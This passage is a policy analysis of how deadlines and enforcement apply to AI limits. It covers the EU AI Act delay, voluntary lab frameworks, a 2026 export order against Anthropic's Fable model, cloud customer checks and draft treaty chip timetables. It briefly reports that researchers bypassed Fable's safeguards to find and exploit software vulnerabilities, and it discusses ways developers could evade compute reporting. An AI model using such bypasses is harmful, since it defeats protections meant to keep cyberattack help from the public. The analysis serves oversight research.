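These are real obstacles. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer in Munich, told TechTarget that the Act defines outcomes, while the standards would give companies a clear list of steps for reaching them. A company that built its compliance system without the standards might have to rebuild it. In Chayes and Chayes's terms, this is a failure of clarity and capacity, and more time is a reasonable response. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, however, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the changes to it "more cosmetic than real", and thinks that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

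Critics also point to the Commission's contacts with industry. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups in which business groups accounted for 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent. These figures don't prove that lobbying caused the delay, since the standards really were late. But companies that wanted the rules weakened had little reason to help finish the standards quickly.

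The Commission's first proposal would have made this problem worse by tying the start of the rules to the availability of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Many of the people who write such standards work for companies that will have to follow them, so industry could have postponed the law by slowing the committees. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500 therefore advises companies not to plan on another extension. But August 2026 was also a fixed date, and if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

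### What companies got without giving anything

The EU attached no conditions to the extension. It could have offered the later date only to companies that registered their high-risk systems by August 2026 and submitted a plan for the remaining work, much as the Mine Ban Treaty requires of states. It would then have had a list of the systems and some idea of which companies were preparing. Guru Sethupathy, who works for a company that sells AI governance software, told TechTarget that businesses should not treat the delay "as an excuse to wait", but the amendment allows them to.

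The delay also gives companies a reason to launch products early. A high-risk system that is on the market before its new compliance date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original law had the same exemption, but the delay extends it to systems that companies launch in the extra 16 months. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave Soares the example of hiring software, which may stay outside the rules indefinitely if a company puts it on the market before 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whenever they were launched.

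This is the same incentive that led American haulage firms to buy older-model trucks before the 2007 diesel standard. It may be weaker for AI, because companies update their software often, while a truck's engine stays the same. How much weaker depends on what regulators count as a significant change. Nobody has yet measured a similar rush to market for AI, and the compliance date is still a year away.

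Surveys provide little evidence of whether companies have used the extra time. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte asked 500 managers in Germany about the Act, and nearly half said that their companies had not yet seriously begun to prepare. The original deadline was then about two years away, and waiting was still sensible for many of them. Surveying the same companies now and again in the autumn of 2027 would show whether they used the extension to prepare or just postponed the work.

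Colorado postponed a similar law for a different reason. In May 2024 it became the first American state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and consumer groups could not agree on the changes, so at a special session in August 2025 lawmakers gave up on a rewrite and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

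The Colorado legislature spent the delay arguing about what the law should require. A company that prepared early risked paying to meet requirements that would never apply, so it was rational to spend the money on lobbying instead. The EU's amendment changed some duties as well as dates, which created the same problem to a lesser degree. Legislators who want companies to prepare should avoid announcing plans to rewrite the law.

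### The Seoul promise

Companies have also set deadlines for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to set out the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, how it would measure risks, and what it would do as a model approached that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level, a commitment that, as written, goes further than anything in the AI Act.

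Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies when they signed, so the promise led to at most nine new ones. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in the ten days before the summit deadline, though xAI's was a draft. Companies faced no penalty for being late, but an international meeting where missing frameworks would be noticed seems to have had some effect.

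xAI said it would replace the draft within three months. It missed that date in May 2025 and published the final version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. The eight companies missing from METR's count included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The count had not grown by the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some of the eight may have thought the promise no longer concerned them. Inflection AI, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit and was no longer competing to build the most capable models.

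Downs and colleagues would expect almost everyone to do something as easy as publishing a policy, so 12 out of 20 is fewer than their theory predicts. Those that published were mostly the leading American laboratories, which were hesitant about the EU's training summary. The difference is most likely due to what each document contains. A company decides what to put in its own safety framework, and the framework makes the company look responsible, while the training summary requires it to disclose facts that could be used against it.

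### What the pledges contain

Researchers at SaferAI, led by Lily Stelling, assessed the twelve frameworks in 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company could have scored 52 per cent just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

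The criteria are strict, and a young industry is likely to do badly against the practices of older ones. But the most important finding, which doesn't depend on the overall scores, is that hardly any company stated numerically how much risk it would accept or named the capabilities at which it would pause development. Without such a threshold, the Seoul promise to stop is too vague for a company to clearly break.

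A second study looked at earlier promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

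A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have had good security that it did not describe. Companies have some reason to keep the details from thieves, but they could let an outside auditor confirm that the protection exists without publishing how it works. The low score on securing model weights matters for any limit on AI because someone who steals a model is not bound by the restrictions its developer accepted.

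Neither study rules out that deadlines make a difference. Without the Paris summit, some of the nine new frameworks might have appeared much later or not at all. But the date was the only precise part of the promise, and companies met it with documents that left them free to continue development.

### The September 2026 accord

In 2026 the laboratories' leaders began asking for limits themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter on pacing AI development, but neither adopted a formal pause. Both had paused training new models after the July hacking incidents and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

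In mid-September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus, he wanted the government to regulate every American frontier developer, with outside audits and evaluators permanently based inside the companies. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

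The companies' reason for not slowing down on their own is that each fears its competitors would continue. Anthropic has said it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about countries, saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. These reasons are plausible, but they explain only why a company would not stop alone. It could still let in evaluators or publish the point at which it would want everyone to stop.

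Two weeks later the White House announced its accord on superintelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The one-page document sets no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding". A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" have four layers of controls and audits, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards. The official says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way.

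Nautilus reports similar complaints from other critics. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies define safety on their own terms. The psychologist Gary Marcus noted that it does not mention pacing, although several signatories had called for pacing two weeks earlier.

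The accord does say that turning its steps into law over time may make sense, and the former CFIUS official found promising ideas in it. A voluntary trial could show which audits work before Congress requires them. That would justify a short period without penalties, provided the companies did the audits and outsiders could see the results.

It is too early to know whether AI companies will use the extra time to comply, because the accord's first deadline is 31 December. CNA reported that officials have met the signatories to discuss progress. In the week of the signing, OpenAI said it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. That was a costly decision, but withholding a finished model does not slow work on the next one. Amodei has not committed Anthropic to the waiting period between models that he suggested for legislation in November, although the company could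 adopt one without anyone's permission.

The same companies have accepted much firmer restrictions when the government gave them little choice. The Center for American Progress reports that earlier in 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Those restrictions covered the release of existing models, and no government has yet ordered a leading laboratory to stop a training run.

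## How does enforcement differ for states, AI labs and cloud providers?

A government can enforce an AI limit on a company in its own territory much faster than on another state. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models within hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. A cloud provider can cut off a customer just as fast, but it first has to know who the customer is and what they are doing.

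| | States | AI laboratories | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compel them | Other states, with sanctions, chip bans or force | Their own government and courts; foreign governments that control a market they need | The same, plus the government that controls exports of their chips |
| Cost of refusing | Lost trade and chips, possibly an attack | Fines, lost sales | Fines, lost supply of new chips |
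| Visibility | Large sites show up in satellite images; secret projects may not | Releases are public, but most training runs are not | Providers know their chips, bills and direct customers |
| Relocation | Cannot move, but can hide work or sponsor it abroad | Can copy models and move staff, but not data centres | Cannot move buildings, but customers can switch provider |
| Speed of compliance | Months to years | Hours to withdraw a model | Hours to cut off a known customer, months to check all of them |

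No court or police force can make a state obey, so other states have to rely on the threats and payments that had mixed results with Syria, Iran and Russia. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced governments as the main threat to an AI agreement. Even a willing state complies slowly, because it first has to gain control over the companies that own most of the hardware. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on what each government could make its own laboratories and cloud providers do.

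### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners. At 5:21 p.m. three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for all users by midnight.

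Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built such a check, or at least kept serving American companies it already knew. But if the government was right about the danger, those weeks would also have given attackers time to use the model.

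The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

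The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department can send one without public consultation or a judge's approval. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the law allows this, because someone who sends Fable a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but it covered foreigners from every country. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

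Anthropic complied with the order before objecting to it. This was probably the quicker way to restore access to its models, since a lawsuit could have taken months and the government lifted the order after 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, their foreign employees. On 30 June it removed the remaining restrictions. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

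According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, OpenAI agreed to the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The earlier export control on Anthropic probably made the request harder to refuse.

R Street argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint and that software has none. In this case Anthropic's servers were the chokepoint, because customers used the models over the internet and never had copies. R Street's objection is much stronger for a model that people have already downloaded.

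The case shows that a large American lab will give up sales overnight when its own government tells it to. An order to abandon a half-finished model that competitors were also building would be harder to obey.

### Licences, fines, injunctions and security agreements

A licence requirement suits an urgent limit because the company is not allowed to act until the government approves. If officials are slow or undecided, the activity stays forbidden. With a fine, the company can go ahead, and the government must then discover and prove the violation.

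Export-control fines show how long that can take. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, illegally shipped machines worth about $126 million to China in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls (BIS, 2026). That was twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows, but less than 1 per cent of the company's annual sales. Bosch paid a proportionally smaller fine, $36 million for shipments to Huawei worth $72 million, partly because it reported its own violations.

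A maximum fine based on the value of a sale would not suit a forbidden training run, because a laboratory that trains a model for its own use sells nothing. The European Union avoids this problem by basing its fines on a company's total turnover.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary one within days, and a company that disobeys risks further penalties for contempt of court. But the government first has to show that a law probably forbids the conduct and that waiting would do serious harm. The United States has no federal limit on training, so the government would have little basis for seeking an injunction.

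A government can also negotiate a security agreement, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does when a foreign investment in an American company raises concerns. The committee has leverage because the companies want their deal approved. By law, the terms must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, as a former CFIUS official explains in Homeland Security Newswire.

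Suppose a laboratory promised that it "will not start a training run above 10^26 operations before 1 July 2027, and will give an auditor its chip records every month". The promise would be effective if the threshold were low enough to exclude dangerous models. The auditor could check compliance every month, and adding a stated penalty would make the promise enforceable. If the laboratory said only that it believed it should do these things, in the style of the White House accord, nobody could show that it had broken its word.

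The commitments that ended the order against Anthropic differ in how easily they can be checked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "work diligently" with the government on standards and releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. A court would struggle to judge whether Anthropic had worked diligently. Anthropic's promise to give government evaluators early access to its most advanced models is easier to check, because the evaluators will know whether they received it. Neither text includes a penalty, but the department could send another letter.

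CFIUS can fine companies that break their agreements with it. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one it had signed when it took over Sprint. But CFIUS cannot require such an agreement from a laboratory that doesn't need approval for foreign investment. For those laboratories, Congress would have to create a similar bargain, for example by making a security agreement a condition of buying large numbers of chips.

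Laboratories could try to escape all these tools by moving abroad. They would have to leave their data centres behind, but they could copy a finished model in hours. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but the Commerce Department revoked those controls along with the rest of the rule, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials who wanted to keep a particular model in the country would now probably have to send its developer a letter before the model left.

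### What cloud providers can see and do

When a laboratory rents chips, the provider has a contract, payment records and usage records. From the number of chips and the hours of use, the provider can calculate the most training the laboratory could have done, without reading its code. For example, 10,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, so a customer who rented that many for that long cannot have reached 10^26. A customer with 30,000 chips could have, and the provider would need to ask what they were for.

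If the answer was unsatisfactory, the provider could close the account within minutes. The customer would lose access to the chips but might already have downloaded a saved copy of the model.

Providers have a commercial reason not to ask such questions, because large customers pay them a great deal, but they sometimes speak up anyway. Findings by Amazon's researchers led to the order against Fable, even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity.

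American cloud providers still have no general duty to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that they verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, as National Law Review explains. The department could then have restricted access for particular people or countries. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule would have been a useful start for enforcing an AI limit because providers would have had to report what some customers were training.

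The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies mainly based on where customers are from. It requires a licence if covered chips will go to a data centre that gives significant computing power to a company from China, Macau, Russia or one of 20 other countries. "Significant" means more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An American or British developer could rent any number of chips for any purpose without triggering the rule.

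The rule reaches foreign data centres through the companies that sell them chips. A supplier must find out whether a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The data centre needs that supplier for its next chips, so it has a strong reason to keep records. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), training a model on behalf of a restricted company.

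### How customers could get round the checks

Customers can divide their work among providers. A developer with 750 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. With 750 from each of 20 unrelated providers, it would need just over six months if it could coordinate them without losing much speed. The rule counts linked data centres together, which stops a single operator from splitting a large order. But competing providers don't share customer lists, so none of the 20 would see the whole run. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and they expect violators to try this if governments ban such runs.

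A customer can also misdescribe its work. The remote-access rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to check what its customer runs.

Some foreign hosts are harder to control. The United States has no comparable leverage over a foreign data centre filled with Chinese chips. A January 2026 rule allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China if the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. American officials would find it hard to check that screening.

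Customer checks do not help when a developer owns its data centre. Google and Meta train largely on their own hardware, so no outside company can report or stop an unusual run. A limit has to bind these developers directly, and inspectors need access to their sites.

The remote-access rule may also be vulnerable in court. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and cloud companies relied on this for years. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority to impose the whole rule without it.

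Data centres that already serve restricted companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Applying could expose them to penalties for past business, because BIS now maintains that some of it has been illegal since 2023 (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026) and wants violators to report themselves. An amnesty for customers declared within the 90 days would have given more operators a reason to come forward.

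### The TikTok deadline

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. ByteDance had offered CFIUS a detailed security agreement in 2022, but officials did not think they could monitor compliance with it well enough. Under the new law, the app stores and hosting firms that TikTok depended on faced fines of up to $5,000 per American user if they continued to serve it after the deadline. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could theoretically reach $850 billion.

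The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The next evening TikTok shut down in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Half the country used TikTok and its owner was in Beijing, but the law still stopped the service on the date Congress had set.

The shutdown lasted less than a day. Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised to delay enforcement and protect the companies that helped restore the app. TikTok came back online on 19 January and thanked him for reassuring its service providers. The law allowed one 90-day extension if a sale was well advanced, but Trump ignored those terms and signed five orders over the next eight months. The last paused enforcement until 23 January 2026.

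Apple and Google were more cautious than the hosting firms and kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February 2025. Although the law had not changed, Apple restored the app after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the company in a letter that it would not face fines, according to a Politico report quoted by Tan in *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok*.

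Tan's request under the Freedom of Information Act made the letters public. At least ten companies had received them, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the network company Akamai, according to a list published by Lawfare. Engadget's *Here are the letters* describes an early version that told Apple and Google they could serve TikTok without legal liability. In April the US Department of Justice went further, telling Google that it had committed no violation and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it.

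These letters were unusual assurances because they protected companies that broke the law, and their legal value is doubtful. A president can decline to enforce a law for a time, but a later administration might argue that nobody had the power to cancel the penalties, and the government generally has five years to sue. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine would have meant an expected loss of $850 million. The companies must have thought the risk was far smaller, or worried more about offending the president in office.

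Chip exporters had only the Commerce Department's general announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule to rely on. Some may have concluded that they could sell to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. A year later the department stated that an older licence requirement had applied to those sales all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Before relying on an official's promise not to enforce a law, a company would be wise to get the promise in writing, as Apple did.

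Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance closed a deal for TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026, a day before the last deadline and just over a year after the first. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the business, just below the law's limit of 20 per cent. Oracle, which had hosted TikTok under one of the letters, took 45 per cent together with the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi. A seven-member, majority-American board oversees the company.

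The extensions led to a sale, perhaps because a ban would have returned if the president had stopped renewing them. But ByteDance kept its American business for another year, and the orders required no fixed steps in return. For AI, Congress could similarly penalise cloud providers and chip suppliers that served a laboratory after it missed a deadline. It would also need to let somebody outside the administration, such as state attorneys general, enforce the law, or a president could again protect everyone who ignored it.

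### When the government owns or protects the company

Most tools that work on companies depend on the government wanting to use them. If a state owns a laboratory, a fine only moves public money from one account to another, and the ministry that should refuse a licence may be running the project. Scher and Thiergart expect states to be involved in future major AI projects. Other governments would then have to rely on sanctions, chip bans or force.

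The United Arab Emirates both invests in American business and imports AI chips. An Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund backs MGX, which holds 15 per cent of TikTok's American business, according to Caixin Global's *TikTok completes US spinoff to keep app online* (2026). In July 2026 the United States allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's promises of investment and its military partnership with Washington. If a state-backed data centre there broke an AI limit, American officials could cut off its chips, but they would have to weigh that against losing an investor and an ally.

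A government may also protect a company it does not own. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after he had resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump had lobbied the board directly. The protection was limited, since the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's major customers, in the same week. But a regulator ordering Nvidia to stop selling a profitable chip would know that the company could appeal to the president.

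Anthropic was in the opposite position in June. The Pentagon had already blacklisted it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against its models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The security concern may still have been genuine, but unequal treatment weakens any limit, because a company has little reason to comply by a deadline if it expects to be punished or protected whatever it does.

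## What can be verified before a limit is fully in force?

Inspectors can confirm within days that a known site has stopped work, but they may need years to establish what its owner did earlier or is doing somewhere else. In 1994 North Korea agreed to let inspectors confirm that work had stopped but postponed the longer investigation, and the deal collapsed before that investigation began. The draft treaties on superintelligence would give governments 120 days to find and register almost all of their AI chips, although some of the best methods for checking what those chips are doing do not exist yet.

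### North Korea freezes its reactors

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated once, from damaged reactor fuel. The IAEA's measurements did not fit this account. The agency concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times since 1989, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

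North Korea refused inspectors' request to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In May 1994 it hastily removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its main reactor before inspectors could set aside a sample. The rods were some of the best evidence of how the reactor had operated and whether anyone had diverted fuel from it. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002), they also contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

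The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed that October, ended the crisis with a series of exchanges. The text, in IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), set this order:

1. North Korea would freeze its reactors and related plants within one month and let the IAEA monitor them.
2. The United States would arrange deliveries of oil, starting within three months and rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the lost energy.
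3. An international consortium would build North Korea two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003.
4. When a "significant portion" of that project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA check its 1992 declaration in full.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

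The freeze worked at the plants it covered. Inspectors arrived on 23 November 1994 and confirmed within a week that three plants had shut down and that construction of two larger reactors had stopped. They stayed for eight years and monitored the sites with seals, cameras and visits at as little as 20 minutes' notice. At the unfinished reactors, they compared new photographs with old ones to check that nobody had resumed building.

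Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, estimated that the two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. That figure assumes that North Korea would have finished the reactors and run them well. But even its small working reactor could have made about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

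Inspectors learned much less about the past. GAO reports that North Korea would not let them install instruments in its waste tanks, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had separated. It also kept them out of some buildings and did not properly account for parts it had made for the unfinished reactors. Meanwhile the evidence in the fuel rods was decaying, because some substances that reveal a rod's history are short-lived. From 1995 the IAEA warned that any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost".

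North Korea could argue that it was complying with the Agreed Framework. The agreement required full cooperation in monitoring the freeze, but it postponed questions about the past and did not mention preserving evidence. American officials thought it implied a duty to preserve evidence, but North Korea disagreed, and inspectors could not enforce a requirement that was not in the text.

### How the postponed question weakened the deal

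In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's declaration. The consortium building reactors there later planned to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005. Inspections therefore had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to avoid further delaying the reactors, which were already years behind schedule.

From 2001, the Bush administration demanded that inspections start at once and warned that it might otherwise suspend the reactor project. North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work. The Agreed Framework set a point by which North Korea had to be in full compliance but no date for starting the inspections, so each side could claim that the text supported it. According to American officials, North Korea also saw the delay as a way to make sure that the United States delivered the reactors.

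The immediate cause of the collapse, however, was uranium enrichment. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which could give it bomb material without the frozen reactors. Niksch dates the programme's start to after 1995, when inspectors were already watching the frozen plants. Some American officials had already wanted to end the deal. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". The consortium suspended the oil deliveries, and in December North Korea lifted the freeze, cut the seals and expelled the inspectors.

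After eight years of the Agreed Framework, the United States still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had, and North Korea still had no new reactor, so neither government had much to lose by walking away. Earlier inspections might still not have saved the agreement, because North Korea could have hidden its enrichment programme from inspectors who were studying old fuel rods.

American officials had expected the deal to protect them if this happened, because North Korea would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. They were right about the reactors, but the 8,000 fuel rods were still in North Korea, in canisters that the United States had helped pay for. Similarly, a government that expelled inspectors from a registered data centre would still have its chips and could use them the same day.

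Preserving the evidence without analysing it would have been a better first step. Inspectors could have sealed a sample of rods and taken readings from the waste tanks, and both sides could have agreed to leave the results unopened until the reactors were nearly ready. North Korea might still have refused. AI developers could deposit sealed copies of their chip purchase records and training logs on the day a limit is agreed. These records don't decay as fuel rods do, but someone can delete them in seconds.

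### The draft treaty's timetable

The two MIRI drafts, If Anyone Builds It's and the later one by Scher and colleagues, set the same deadlines for declaring chips.

| When | What a government must do |
|---|---|
| First day | Stop training runs above 10^24 operations, and report runs above 10^22 before they start |
| By day 120 | Register all chip clusters above the size limit and bring them into declared sites |
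| At least every 90 days | Update the register |
| 14 days before chips move | Give notice of the transfer |
| Within 24 hours of an order | Let inspectors into a suspected site |

A set of connected chips exceeds the size limit if it has more computing power than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents). The register must list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The connections matter because chips have to exchange data quickly to train a large model together. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, so that an owner can't write off a working chip as scrap.

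Scher and colleagues made some of these rules stricter. The earlier draft requires only that the treaty's agency have a chance to observe a transfer of chips, while theirs requires approval before the transfer can go ahead. The earlier draft also treats a reported training run as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. In theirs, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

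The 24-hour rule applies to challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where a government suspects a violation. While inspectors wait, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should stop anyone from driving away with a large number of chips. But in 24 hours, 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform most of a 10^24 FLOP training run, and the operator could also delete its records. The drafts therefore add continuous monitoring at declared sites. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which protects it from harassment but forces other governments to choose their targets carefully.

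### Finding the chips in stages

Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, rather than find every cluster at once. The table uses their calculations.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
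| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the target date is about when the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters could finish one well before any search was complete, so inspectors have to be at those sites on the first day. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large facilities, so inspecting them would quickly bring most of the world's computing capacity under monitoring.

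The last row does not fit the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register clusters of every size. A government that searched diligently might still be in breach for more than a year. The text could set one deadline for declaring the clusters a government already knows about and a later one for completing the search. A late discovery would then not automatically look like bad faith.

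Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips. Their plan reduces this risk by requiring every owner of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to report it to its own government on the first day. Only the search is staged, so an owner who fails to report breaks the rule immediately, even if no one searches for months.

A government could compare these reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. It could also interview the technicians who build data centres, buy chips from owners who would rather sell them than move them, and investigate smugglers. Foreign inspectors would have less access and might see only samples of the sales records, so they would rely more on satellite images, electricity data and intelligence.

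An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, since 100 chips need only 70 kilowatts.

Small errors in the count would matter a great deal. Suppose sales records show that a country received a million H100-equivalents, and its register and destruction certificates account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 14 hours at full speed. Scher and colleagues therefore judge the risk by the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

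Smuggling makes an exact count even harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Like Iraq before 2003, it might be unable to prove that its declaration was complete. Offering owners of smuggled chips amnesty and compensation would probably bring in more chips than threatening prosecution.

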